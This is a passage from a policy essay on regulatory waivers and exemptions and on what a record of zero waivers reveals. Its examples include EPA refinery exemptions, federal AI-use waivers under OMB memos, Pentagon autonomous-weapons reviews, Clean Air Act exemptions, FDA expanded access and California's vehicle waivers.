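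The EPA's exemption decisions of 31 August 2026 removed another 1.76 billion credits from the requirement for 2025. The agency plans to propose adding any shortfall beyond its projection to refiners' obligations for 2026 and 2027, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *EPA Announces Action on 2025 Small Refinery Exemptions and Related Actions* (2026). That would protect renewable fuel producers at the expense of refineries without exemptions.

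### What the EPA still withholds

In 2022, an EPA rule ended confidentiality for some details of biofuel blending exemption petitions filed from July of that year. The agency first posted applicants' names with a batch of refusals, as Manitoba Co-operator's *U.S. EPA denies nearly all biofuel blending exemption petitions* reported. It now names each refinery and states whether the refinery received a full exemption, a half exemption or none.

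The EPA still does not publish the reason for each result. The outcome depends mainly on a score that the Energy Department gives the refinery, and the EPA keeps these scores in confidential appendices. The agency wrote in August 2026 that its review of other facts about individual refineries had not changed any of the decisions. A competitor can therefore read the EPA's long legal explanation without learning why Calumet's Montana refinery received a full exemption and Big West Oil received only half of one. Representatives of 11 refineries told GAO in 2022 that they could not work out the reasons for their own scores.

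The EPA withholds the appendices because refineries claim that the information in them is confidential, and it has not yet ruled on those claims. By 2020 it was already giving the same explanation for withholding names.

Naming applicants does not seem to have discouraged them. The August 2025 batch contained 24 petitions for 2022, and the agency had 34 to decide for 2025. An exemption can save a refinery a lot of money, and most applicants now get one. Publicity probably deters weak requests only if the regulator also refuses them.

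### Medical trials without consent

The EPA tells the public about an exemption after granting it, but one exception in American drug regulation requires publicity beforehand. Researchers must normally get a patient's consent before testing a treatment, but someone unconscious after a car crash cannot give it, and relatives may not arrive in time. Since 1996 an FDA regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some emergency trials without consent. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patient must stand to benefit. Researchers must also show that they could not practicably run the trial otherwise.

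An ethics board must approve the trial. Before the trial begins, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. They must also publicly disclose their plans, the risks and the expected benefits. Afterward, they must publish the results and describe the kinds of people they enrolled. If a board refuses a trial for not meeting the conditions, the company or institution sponsoring it must tell the FDA and any other board considering a similar trial. This keeps the sponsor from quietly taking a rejected plan to a more lenient board.

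There is little evidence that consultation changes the trials. Studies have mostly measured how many people would accept being enrolled, not whether the plan changed in response. Large changes also seem unlikely, because a trial at dozens of hospitals has to follow the same procedure at each. Objections in one town might keep its hospital out of the trial, or lead researchers to offer bracelets that let residents opt out in advance.

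Consultation also depends on what the sponsor discloses. In the mid-2000s American hospitals tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on badly injured patients after consulting local residents. Critics objected that the public had not been clearly told that some patients would keep receiving the substitute in hospital, where real blood was available. Newspapers later reported that the manufacturer had not published an earlier trial in which several patients who received PolyHeme had heart attacks. The hospitals completed the emergency trial. More patients died in the PolyHeme group, though the difference could have been due to chance, and the product never reached the American market.

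The duty to publish results would be particularly useful for AI waivers that affect people who cannot refuse, such as callers to an ambulance service. Anyone can check whether a sponsor has published its results, but a sponsor can hold a public meeting and ignore what people say there. M-25-21 directs agencies to seek public feedback on high-impact AI, but a waiver can remove this safeguard.

### Publication duties for federal AI waivers

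OMB receives the evidence for each waiver within 30 days, but the public gets only a summary of the waiver and its justification. Agencies had to post these summaries by 3 April 2026. The OMB memo also requires an agency with no active waivers or determinations to say so publicly. Otherwise, an empty web page could mean either that the agency has none or that nobody has updated the page.

Under the 2025 reporting guidance, an agency can leave an AI use out of its public inventory if disclosure would conflict with the law or government policy, but it must release any details it can. OMB does not allow agencies to withhold a use just because it is internal, or to conceal inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment.

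If an agency waives safeguards for an undisclosed use, it must still publish how many such uses there are and how many requirements it waived for each. Suppose a law-enforcement agency has waived one safeguard for one undisclosed system and five for another. The public would learn both numbers, and a congressional committee would know to ask about the second system first. The Defense Department must also report waivers, although it does not have to publish an inventory.

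Agencies have complied unevenly. FedScoop contacted 28 of them around the April deadline. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories. The General Services Administration had posted one without risk levels, so readers could not tell which uses needed the safeguards. Most inventories did not mention waivers.

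The Energy Department's waiver for the search tool at Los Alamos shows how little an agency may disclose. In its inventory entry, as FedScoop quoted it, the department stated that the chief AI officer had waived the independent review and reported the waiver to OMB. The quoted entry identifies the system and the requirement but gives no reason or end date for the waiver.

OMB could easily improve these notices. Neither the memo nor the guidance requires a summary to state how long the waiver will last, or requires a total for the whole government. OMB could publish that total itself, because it already receives a report on every waiver that an agency grants or revokes. Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that waivers may become more common as agencies refine their procedures, and a monthly total would show whether they do.

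### Changes to a company's own framework

AI companies usually relax their own safety rules by rewriting them, and California now requires large developers to disclose material changes. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

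Anthropic was already publishing its changes, so outsiders could read and dispute its reasons for giving up the promise to pause. SB 53 requires the same of competitors that might have preferred not to publish theirs. But the public may learn of a change up to a month after it takes effect, and the company doesn't have to convince any official that the change is justified.

A developer may also be able to relax a safeguard without changing its framework. OpenAI's framework already includes the clause about rivals' unguarded models, so using it might not count as a modification. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly when it uses the clause, but another company could write a similar clause without that promise. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, so some of these decisions would become public then. Legislators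 could close the gap by requiring a notice whenever a developer uses an exception in its framework.

### Trade secrets

Refineries support their petitions with tax filings, business plans and letters from lenders, which competitors could exploit. Bills introduced in the 2019–2020 Congress would have removed confidential status from information in these petitions. That would have exposed weak claims, but it might also have deterred refineries with good claims from petitioning.

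The EPA could instead publish each refinery's score with a short explanation of what raised or lowered it, and keep the underlying documents private. It could release more after a few years, when the figures would be little use to a rival. It should also decide what is confidential before it rules on the exemption. An applicant in a hurry would then have a reason to claim secrecy only where it mattered, and claims could not remain undecided for years.

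SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security from the documents they publish. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years. An investigator can then check whether a company removed information for a permitted reason or to hide a weak argument.

### Security

An agency that announces it has not tested a particular system against intrusion may help intruders choose a target. But an attacker learns little from a waiver notice that people cannot yet appeal against a system's decisions, or that staff have not finished their training. The agency should therefore have to justify withholding each detail.

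OMB's totals for hidden uses are a good compromise, but outsiders have to trust the agency's count. An inspector general could see the full list and publicly confirm the number. The agency could also set a date for releasing the details, such as 90 days after it puts the missing safeguard in place.

### Quieter routes

Only waivers have a publication deadline, so an official who wants to avoid attention has another reason to grant an exception through a determination instead. The published number of waivers may then fall while the number of untested systems stays the same.

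A single public register would remove much of this incentive. Agencies would enter waivers, determinations, pilot exemptions and extensions in the same form and under the same deadline, much as EU suppliers must register systems they have judged not to be high-risk. The register should include requests as well as decisions, even requests sent by email, as some have been under the Clean Air Act.

Agencies also need a reason to keep the register complete. An unpublished waiver currently has the same effect as a published one, so the rule could say that no exception takes effect until it appears on the register. An official who forgot or avoided the notice would then be running the system in breach of the rule. For a secret system, the agency would enter only the updated totals. In an emergency, it could act first and publish within two days.

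Publicity may also make officials more likely to refuse requests they should grant, since a harmful approval attracts more blame than a harmful refusal. The register should therefore include refusals, with the official's estimate of the harm each one will do. Refused applicants could ask to stay anonymous, since later applicants need to know the reason for a refusal more than the applicant's name.

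## What a record of zero waivers shows

Suppose the regulator in charge of the hypothetical ninety-day test reports that it has not granted a single waiver in two years. A legislator might take this as proof that the rule is strong, but at least six situations could produce the same figure:

- Every developer completed the test.
- Some developers could not complete it but never applied for a waiver, because applying took too long or they expected a refusal.
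- The regulator determined that the awkward models were not "powerful", or developers kept them just under the computing threshold.
- The regulator gave late developers extensions.
- Some developers released untested models, and nobody recorded it.
- The test is so easy that any model passes.

Only the first is clearly good news. From outside, the last looks exactly like it, because in both cases every developer complies.

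### Counting every system once

An auditor can tell most of these situations apart by accounting for every system and not only for those with waivers. On any given date:

**presumed covered = compliant + waived + extended or piloted + determined out + withdrawn + non-compliant**

Each system counts once. If a system has a waiver for one safeguard but also lacks another without permission, it counts as non-compliant. The equation is true by definition, so it can't show that an agency behaves well, but an agency that fills it in has to say what happened to each system.

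Here are two invented agencies with 40 systems each:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed covered | 40 | 40 |
| Compliant | 33 | 5 |
| Waived | 0 | 0 |
| Extended or piloted | 2 | 14 |
| Determined out | 4 | 15 |
| Withdrawn | 1 | 1 |
| Non-compliant | 0 | 5 |

Both can truthfully announce that they have granted no waivers. The announcement reveals only that the other five terms add up to 40.

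A rise in waivers can be an improvement. If six of Agency B's determinations were wrong and it replaced them with waivers, its waiver count would rise from zero to six. Those six systems would then have a risk assessment and a yearly review, which they lacked before.

The equation omits any system that an agency never lists as presumed covered, so reclassifying systems beforehand shrinks the total on the left. Also, "compliant" means only that a system meets the rule, however little the rule requires.

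### What is known about US federal agencies

The Biden administration's memo M-24-10 required agencies to put safeguards in place for AI uses that affect people's rights or safety by 1 December 2024, or stop using the systems. The federal council of chief information officers published its *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* two weeks later. Agencies had flagged 227 such uses, and 206 of them (91%) had an extension of up to a year. Extensions are separate from waivers, so a count of waivers alone would leave out all 206.

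OMB granted the extensions after considering why each agency was late, how it would limit the risk in the meantime, and which services might stop if the AI went offline. The safeguards that agencies most often asked to postpone included independent evaluations and impact assessments, which agencies use to find out what could go wrong.

The number of flagged uses later rose to 351, according to Brookings. The 206 extensions belong to the earlier, smaller list, so 206 out of 351 is not the share of uses that received one. M-25-21 replaced the old memo in April 2025, before the extensions ran out, and set a new deadline of 3 April 2026. A system that was late in December 2024 could therefore have 16 months to catch up without its agency asking for a second extension.

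In the 2025 inventory, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI. They classed 445 as high-impact, and FedScoop counted another 110 that they had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. The known figures fill in only part of the equation:

| | December 2024 | 2025 inventory and April 2026 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed covered | 227 | 555 (445 + 110) |
| Compliant | At most 21 | No total |
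| Waived | No total | One reported, for a use labelled not high-impact |
| Extended or piloted | 206 extended | No total |
| Determined out | No total | 110 |
| Withdrawn | No total | A few reported by individual agencies |
| Non-compliant | No total | No total |

The 555 include uses that agencies are still developing or testing, as well as some they have retired. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, but in April it listed only 90 as deployed.

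The one reported waiver covers the Los Alamos search tool, which the Energy Department labelled not high-impact, so there may be no waivers among the 445 high-impact uses. But FedScoop noted that the department also filled in the tool's safeguard entries, so the waiver may have come from staff who were being extra careful and applied the rule to a tool that did not need it.

### Which explanations fit the federal record

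Universal compliance does not explain the record of zero waivers. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as "in-progress" and no completed independent review. The State Department listed two high-impact uses without information about how people could appeal. FedScoop reported no waiver for any of these three uses.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information, which suggests that the problem was widespread. This does not prove that 85% lacked a safeguard, because an official may have tested a system and left the box blank, and agencies filed many of these entries before the April deadline. But when the box is blank and there is no waiver, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency did the work.

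Agencies may also have seen little need for waivers. A waiver requires writing a risk assessment and reporting to OMB, and an official who misses the deadline and keeps the system running avoids both. If nobody penalises the official, getting a waiver is more work than going without one. Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that waivers could show how the safeguards are "really going". On that view, the first few dozen waivers would be a sign that agencies had begun to take the requirements seriously.

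Determinations explain some of the missing waivers, though the figures do not show widespread relabelling. Of the uses that Brookings could match between the two years, 175 kept their label and 32 lost it. The share of all uses that agencies flagged fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, partly because NASA went from reporting 18 uses to 425, mostly research. Without NASA, the share would have fallen only to about 14%.

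A larger gap is that Brookings could not match 144 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024 (all but the 175 and the 32) to any entry in the 2025 inventory. Some agencies probably retired or renamed them, and others may have dropped them from the list. Many entries lack a permanent identification number, so nobody outside the agencies can follow them from year to year.

The figures are also limited because agencies report on themselves, and some offices are unsure what to include. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used in other agencies. These omissions probably include some of the government's riskiest uses of AI.

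### Autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* offers two explanations. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or officials had waived the review. The directive's exemptions suggest a third explanation, that autonomous weapons existed but fell into categories exempt from review.

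The 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles. Among the weapons it does cover, four kinds need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment;
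- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, on the same two conditions;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as radio waves that stall an engine.

The first category depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Suppose a missile can recognise bombers by itself. If an operator sends it after one particular flight of bombers, the directive treats it as semi-autonomous. If the operator tells the same missile to attack any bomber in the area, it is autonomous and needs the review, because a general class of targets does not count as a specific group. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon in the second way without approval, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

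There are good reasons for some of these exemptions. The Navy has used Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, since 1980. When missiles arrive faster than a person can track them, the operator switches it to automatic. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that ordinary weapons reviews are enough for such defences. He points out that Phalanx has protected ships from missiles in the Red Sea.

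The 2023 revision widened the exemptions, however. It added one for defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", since almost any weapon on a robot in enemy territory could be there to defend it. The revision also let people supervise exempt defence systems remotely over a network. If the enemy cuts the connection, the weapon may still fire with nobody watching. Both changes mean that fewer weapons need a review, so fewer could ever need a waiver.

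Horowitz's defence of the directive also supports the explanation that the rule requires little. He describes the senior review as a simple checklist based on rules that every weapon must already meet. It does not restrict research, prototypes or experiments. In 2019, the most advanced autonomous weapons may not yet have reached the stage at which a review begins.

The waiver for urgent military need has few conditions. Any of four senior officials, all of whom take part in the reviews, may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for one. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. For exemptions, however, it says Pentagon guidance must require staff to document why a weapon needs no review, once before development and again before fielding, and an auditor with access could count those documents.

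The public now knows less about US reviews of lethal autonomous weapons than it did in 2019. After the Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported that officials could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. One unnamed expert at the department said that the process had started but that the details were classified. In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) stated that the United States was "not known to currently have" lethal autonomous weapons. By March 2026, the *Defense Primer* (2026) said only that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing such weapons or already had them.

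A Pentagon official gave a more reassuring account in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026, saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop". If that were literally true, every American weapon would be semi-autonomous, and a record of zero reviews would follow by definition. But Horowitz notes that the directive never mentions a human in the loop, and that senior officials use the phrase loosely.

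To get better information, Congress passed a law in December 2024 that requires the Pentagon to report each year to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver. A law for the 2026 fiscal year also requires notice of each waiver within 30 days. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the notice must be unclassified and must describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. They recommend that Congress also require a notice when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, because an old waiver might otherwise not appear in later reports.

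These reports go to the committees, and no public count of reviews or waivers appears to exist. The committees may therefore know whether the number of waivers is still zero, but voters do not.

The number of reviews should become more informative as autonomous weapons spread. The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command partly operational by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the military fields thousands of such weapons and still reports no reviews, it can no longer explain the zero by saying it has nothing to review.

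The directive may also change, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would protect soldiers and allies if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). If an update widened the exempt categories again, reviews and waivers could both stay near zero while the number of autonomous weapons grew.

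### A presidential power that went unused for decades

A long record of zero waivers is also weak evidence of how officials will use an exception next year. Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollution for up to two years. The president must determine that the technology to meet the limit is not available and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. The president can renew an exemption for up to two years at a time and must report each one to Congress. The current clause dates from 1990, but no president used it until 2025.

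For 35 years, no president granted an exemption under the clause, partly because plants did not need one. The test for an exemption sounds demanding, and plants had an easier way to get more time. Regulators could give a plant an extra year to install equipment, and many coal plants received that extension after the EPA set its first national limits on their mercury emissions in 2012.

In March 2025 the EPA invited companies to email it by the end of the month to request presidential exemptions from nine sets of limits. On 8 April, Trump exempted about 70 coal plants from requirements that the EPA had added in 2024, including a tighter limit on soot, which carries toxic metals, and a stricter mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. Later proclamations covered chemical plants, companies that sterilise medical equipment, iron-ore processors and others. By the end of the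 year, more than 180 facilities had exemptions, although Congress had not changed the clause.

The administration argued that the necessary technology did not exist in a commercially viable form that plants could install by the deadline. It said the 2024 requirements would force coal plants to close, which would weaken the electricity supply and make the country more dependent on foreign energy. For the sterilisers, it cited the risk of a shortage of sterile medical equipment.

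A shortage of sterile equipment would be a serious harm that regulators should weigh. The claim that the technology isn't available is harder to accept for coal. In 2024 the EPA found that the great majority of coal plants already met the tighter soot limit. If most plants comply, the technology is available in the ordinary sense, even if some owners would find it expensive. The coal proclamation also gave the same reasons for every plant on its list, so a reader can't tell which plants lacked the technology. The EPA's water variance, by contrast, requires each plant to show how it differs from the others.

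Environmental and community groups sued over the coal exemptions in June 2025 and over other exemptions later. They argue that the technology exists and that the president did not meet the legal test. They may have trouble getting a court to decide that question, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that when a statute leaves a decision to the president's discretion, courts cannot review how the president used it. The groups have to persuade judges that the two conditions in section 112(i)(4) are limits on the president's power, not questions left to the president's judgement.

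In February 2026 the EPA repealed the main 2024 requirements for coal plants and kept the 2012 limits. It said that the 2012 limits already protected public health and that the 2024 additions cost too much for what they achieved. After the repeal, coal plants no longer needed their exemptions, which were due to run from July 2027, when the 2024 requirements would have taken effect, until July 2029.

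The repeal moved the coal plants from "waived" to "compliant", though none of them cut its pollution. An auditor who looked only at the totals in 2028 would see few exemptions and excellent compliance. The auditor should therefore measure each plant against both the old limit and the new one.

Rules for AI contain similar unused powers. The chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security has had a broad waiver power only since October 2026. If the officer grants no waivers in the first year, that will be weak evidence about the second, especially if a new officer or secretary takes over. The wording of a waiver clause and the number of people who must agree to its use are better guides to what could happen than a short record of zero waivers.

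### Requests that the FDA almost never refuses

A refusal rate close to zero can mislead in the other direction. Under a programme called expanded access, a doctor can ask the FDA to let a patient with a serious illness and no good alternative take a drug that the agency has not yet approved. Congress's auditors at the GAO reported in 2017 that the FDA had allowed 99% of the nearly 5,800 requests it received from 2012 to 2015.

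The FDA's 99% approval rate leaves out refusals by manufacturers, which are probably most of the refusals. Before a doctor can apply for an exception, the manufacturer must agree to supply the drug, and the law does not oblige it to. The manufacturer may have made too little of the drug, or it may fear that a very sick patient will die while taking it and that the death will hurt the drug's chances of approval.

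In 2014, for example, the company Chimerix declined to give its experimental antiviral drug to Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with a life-threatening infection. After a public campaign, Chimerix and the FDA quickly arranged a small trial, and he received the drug. If the company had kept refusing, its refusal would not have appeared in the FDA's statistics.

To measure how hard it is to get an unapproved drug, researchers would need to know how many patients asked the manufacturers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients ask, the manufacturers agree to supply 300 of them, and the FDA approves 297 of those requests. The FDA's approval rate is 99%, but a patient's chance of getting the drug is about 30%.

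Misreading such a figure can lead legislators to fix the wrong thing. In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients take unapproved drugs without asking the FDA. But the FDA had refused almost nobody who asked, and manufacturers can still decline to supply the drugs.

Waivers for AI could have the same hidden stage. If an agency's lawyers tell project managers informally which requests the chief AI officer would reject, the managers will drop those requests. The officer may then approve every remaining request without being lax, or receive none even though some projects need waivers.

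### How much a zero should change an observer's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an agency follows the rule or evades it by relabelling systems. All the percentages in this example are invented:

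| Evidence | Probability if the agency evades the rule | Probability if it follows the rule | Likelihood ratio | Chance of evasion after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero waivers | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Determinations for more than half of presumed uses | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| Determinations for half or fewer | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 31% |

A record of zero waivers is common under both explanations, because an agency that evades the rule seldom needs a waiver and an agency that follows it may not need one either. The record therefore raises the observer's estimate of the probability of evasion only from 50% to 55%. The rate of determinations changes the estimate much more, because an agency that evades the rule does so by relabelling.

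Each row starts again from 50%. The observer should not simply multiply the ratios together, because the two pieces of evidence are linked. An agency that relabels its difficult systems has fewer left that could need a waiver.

The result depends heavily on how often honest agencies make determinations. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses is broad, so an agency might have good reasons to remove half the entries. If 40% of honest agencies, rather than 10%, exceeded one half, the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5 and the chance of evasion from 86% to 60%. Nobody yet knows the figure for federal agencies.

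Even without that figure, the rate helps inspectors decide where to look first. Across the government, 110 of the 555 uses in the equation (about 20%) ended in a determination. At the Department of Homeland Security, 46 of 97 active uses (47%) did. The higher rate does not show that the department evades the rule, since many of its determinations may be right. But it gives an inspector with time to visit only one department a better reason to choose this one than its number of waivers does.

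The rate of determinations leaves out any system that the agency never presumed to be high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services, with its two high-impact uses, could therefore have a low rate and still have missed many systems.

### Checks for an auditor

An auditor who wants to know what a zero means should start with the total on the left of the equation, since every other figure depends on it. The agency's own inventory is not enough. Purchase records, software licences and lists of user accounts can reveal AI systems that nobody reported, such as the Small Business Administration's fraud-detection pilot. The auditor can then run these checks:

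- **Follow last year's systems forward.** Each one should appear this year under the same identification number or have a record of its retirement. The auditor should ask about every system that disappeared, and look for a new entry that does the same job under another name.
- **Compare missing safeguards with waivers.** A deployed high-impact system with an unfinished test and no waiver or extension is non-compliant, whatever the agency's summary says. This check needs little more than a spreadsheet, and it would have picked out NASA's unfinished review at once.
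- **Re-examine a random sample of determinations.** The reviewers should see how staff use the system and not only read the written justification. Their error rate would also supply the figure missing from the likelihood calculation.
- **Add up the time in extensions and pilots.** A system on its third extension has in practice been excused from the rule. The auditor should measure from the original deadline, even if a new memo has replaced it.
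- **Ask people who did not apply.** A short confidential survey of project managers could ask whether they had considered a waiver, who discouraged them and what they did instead.
- **Look for systems that failed.** If a test has never led anyone to change, delay or stop a system, it may be too easy. The auditor could submit a system with a known fault and see whether the test finds it.

The regulator could also apply the last check to the hypothetical ninety-day test by training a model to help attackers break into networks and secretly giving it to the laboratory. If the laboratory passed the model, the two years without a waiver would show only that the test was easy to pass. If the laboratory caught it, the regulator should still find out how many developers had never sent their models in.

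## When repeated exceptions should change the rule

In the 1970s the US government controlled the price of much of the country's oil and limited how much petrol each filling station could buy. Companies hurt by these rules could ask the Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals for an exception. The legal scholar Peter Schuck studied the office's decisions in *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (1984), which the Cato Institute's *Dispensing Justice at DOE* summarises. He found that an office meant to correct unfair results had ended up making energy policy.

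Under petrol rationing, the department based each station's monthly allowance on what the station had bought in the same month of 1972. Demand had since changed enormously, but the department kept the formula and expected the exceptions office to adjust allowances station by station. That worked until Iranian oil supplies stopped in 1979. The office's backlog rose from 926 cases in January to nearly 10,000 by September. A more recent base year would probably have settled many of those cases at once.

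In another case, Schuck thinks the office used an exception mainly to goad the department into writing a proper rule. The oil company Sohio was selling cheap Alaskan oil under a subsidy scheme, and its competitors asked the office to abolish the subsidy. The office had no power to do that, so it ordered Sohio to pay $14 million into a special Treasury account. The department wrote the rule two months later.

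Exceptions can also delay reform, because the companies most likely to complain about a bad rule are often the first to be excused from it. The office excused many small refiners from paying into a scheme that compensated companies without access to price-controlled oil. It used an informal formula that gave different results for similar refiners, and sometimes for the same refiner from one year to the next. But the formula satisfied enough refiners that, in Schuck's view, it may have reduced the pressure on Congress to settle the matter.

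Schuck concluded that officials who see one applicant at a time get a distorted picture of an industry. He wanted competitors to hear about requests earlier and be able to challenge the evidence, and outside groups to help write the criteria. Decades later, ACUS advised agencies to consider revising a rule after approving many similar waivers, but did not say how many.

### Waiving the main parts of a statute

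*In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013), by the lawyers David Barron and Todd Rakoff, argues that officials should make policy through waivers if Congress has authorized them to. They use "big waiver" to mean a power to set aside a statute's central requirements, rather than to relieve a few unusual cases of hardship.

Their main argument is that statutes go out of date and Congress seldom updates them. If Congress writes detailed requirements and lets an agency waive them, the law can adapt without a new vote. They also compare big waivers with the usual alternative, in which Congress gives an agency a vague goal and lets it write all the rules. With a big waiver, Congress has at least stated its own policy, which stays in force until the agency justifies a departure.

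The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 is one of their examples. It required schools to bring every pupil up to standard in reading and mathematics by 2014, which almost no state could do. It also let the education secretary waive most of its requirements. From 2012 the Obama administration granted waivers to more than 40 states. In return, states had to adopt policies the administration favoured, such as judging teachers partly by their pupils' progress.

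Critics objected that the secretary was writing a new education law. Congress had never voted for the conditions, and a state facing penalties under the old law could hardly refuse them. Epstein distrusts this kind of bargain, which may also let an agency avoid the procedures for writing an ordinary rule.

Congress replaced the act in December 2015 and limited the conditions that a secretary can attach to waivers. So Barron and Rakoff were right that waivers can keep an outdated statute workable. But for almost four years most states followed a policy that Congress had not passed, and the old act did not require anyone to end that arrangement. A legislature that grants waiver power could require the agency to propose an amendment once, say, a quarter of the covered parties hold waivers. It could also forbid conditions unrelated to the waived requirement.

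### California's stricter car standards

The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal ones, whereas most exceptions let someone do less than a rule requires. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new vehicles, because carmakers feared having to meet a different one in every state. Congress let California apply for waivers because the state had begun controlling vehicle pollution a decade before the federal government.

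*California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) sets out the test for granting California a waiver. California must determine that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can then refuse the waiver only if that determination is arbitrary, if California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards conflict with the Clean Air Act's section on federal vehicle standards. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and has refused only one in full.

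A senator from California predicted in 1967 that his state would act as a "testing agent" for the country. The federal government borrowed much of its first set of emission standards from California. In 1988 the state began requiring new cars to carry devices that detect faults in their pollution controls, and two years later Congress required the devices nationwide.

Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, as long as they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. Because the copies must be exact, carmakers face at most two sets of standards. By May 2025 seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards, and California's air regulator estimated that states following its standards accounted for 39.7% of new cars and other light vehicles.

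An exception that far-reaching affects people who had no say in it. Makers and sellers of petrol argue that California's standards reduce demand for their product across much of the country. In 2025 Congress helped them by repealing three recent waivers, including the one that allowed California to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. The EPA had relabelled the waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a new rule by a simple majority. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that the act did not cover the waivers, according to EDF's *Senate Parliamentarian Confirms California Clean Vehicle Waivers Not Subject to Congressional Review*, but Congress used it anyway. The repeal also bars the EPA from granting a waiver in substantially the same form.

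California and other states sued. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). The case was still pending in November.

The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, the oldest from 2009, and said in EPA (2026) that the law required it to. This time a court intervened before Congress voted. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell temporarily barred the EPA from relabelling California's vehicle waivers as rules. The EPA had stated in the waivers that they were not rules. It gave no reason for changing its position and argued that it had not reclassified anything. Howell also rejected the idea that a waiver becomes a rule because other states choose to follow it, since a decision about one party can affect many others without being a rule.

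Howell ruled similarly nine days later on waivers for ships and harbour craft. The administration appealed against the first ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). In November senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn it, arguing that the judge had interfered with Congress's control of its own procedures. *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers.

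The EPA has a point that a policy covering two-fifths of new cars deserves a national debate. Congress can hold that debate by considering an ordinary amendment to the Clean Air Act. Relabelling a waiver years after granting it makes every older waiver insecure, even though states and manufacturers have planned around them.

The design could suit AI. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing certain AI laws for ten years. If it passes such a ban, it could let one or two states apply to keep stricter safety rules and let other states copy them word for word. Developers would face two sets of rules instead of fifty, and federal officials could see which stricter requirements worked.

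### The SANDBOX Act

Through programmes called regulatory sandboxes, several governments now offer to relax rules for AI companies to learn whether the rules are needed. The *SANDBOX Act*, which Senator Ted Cruz proposed in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would create a federal sandbox. Companies could apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for waivers of almost any federal regulation that hinders an AI product. The waivers could not cover statutes or state laws.

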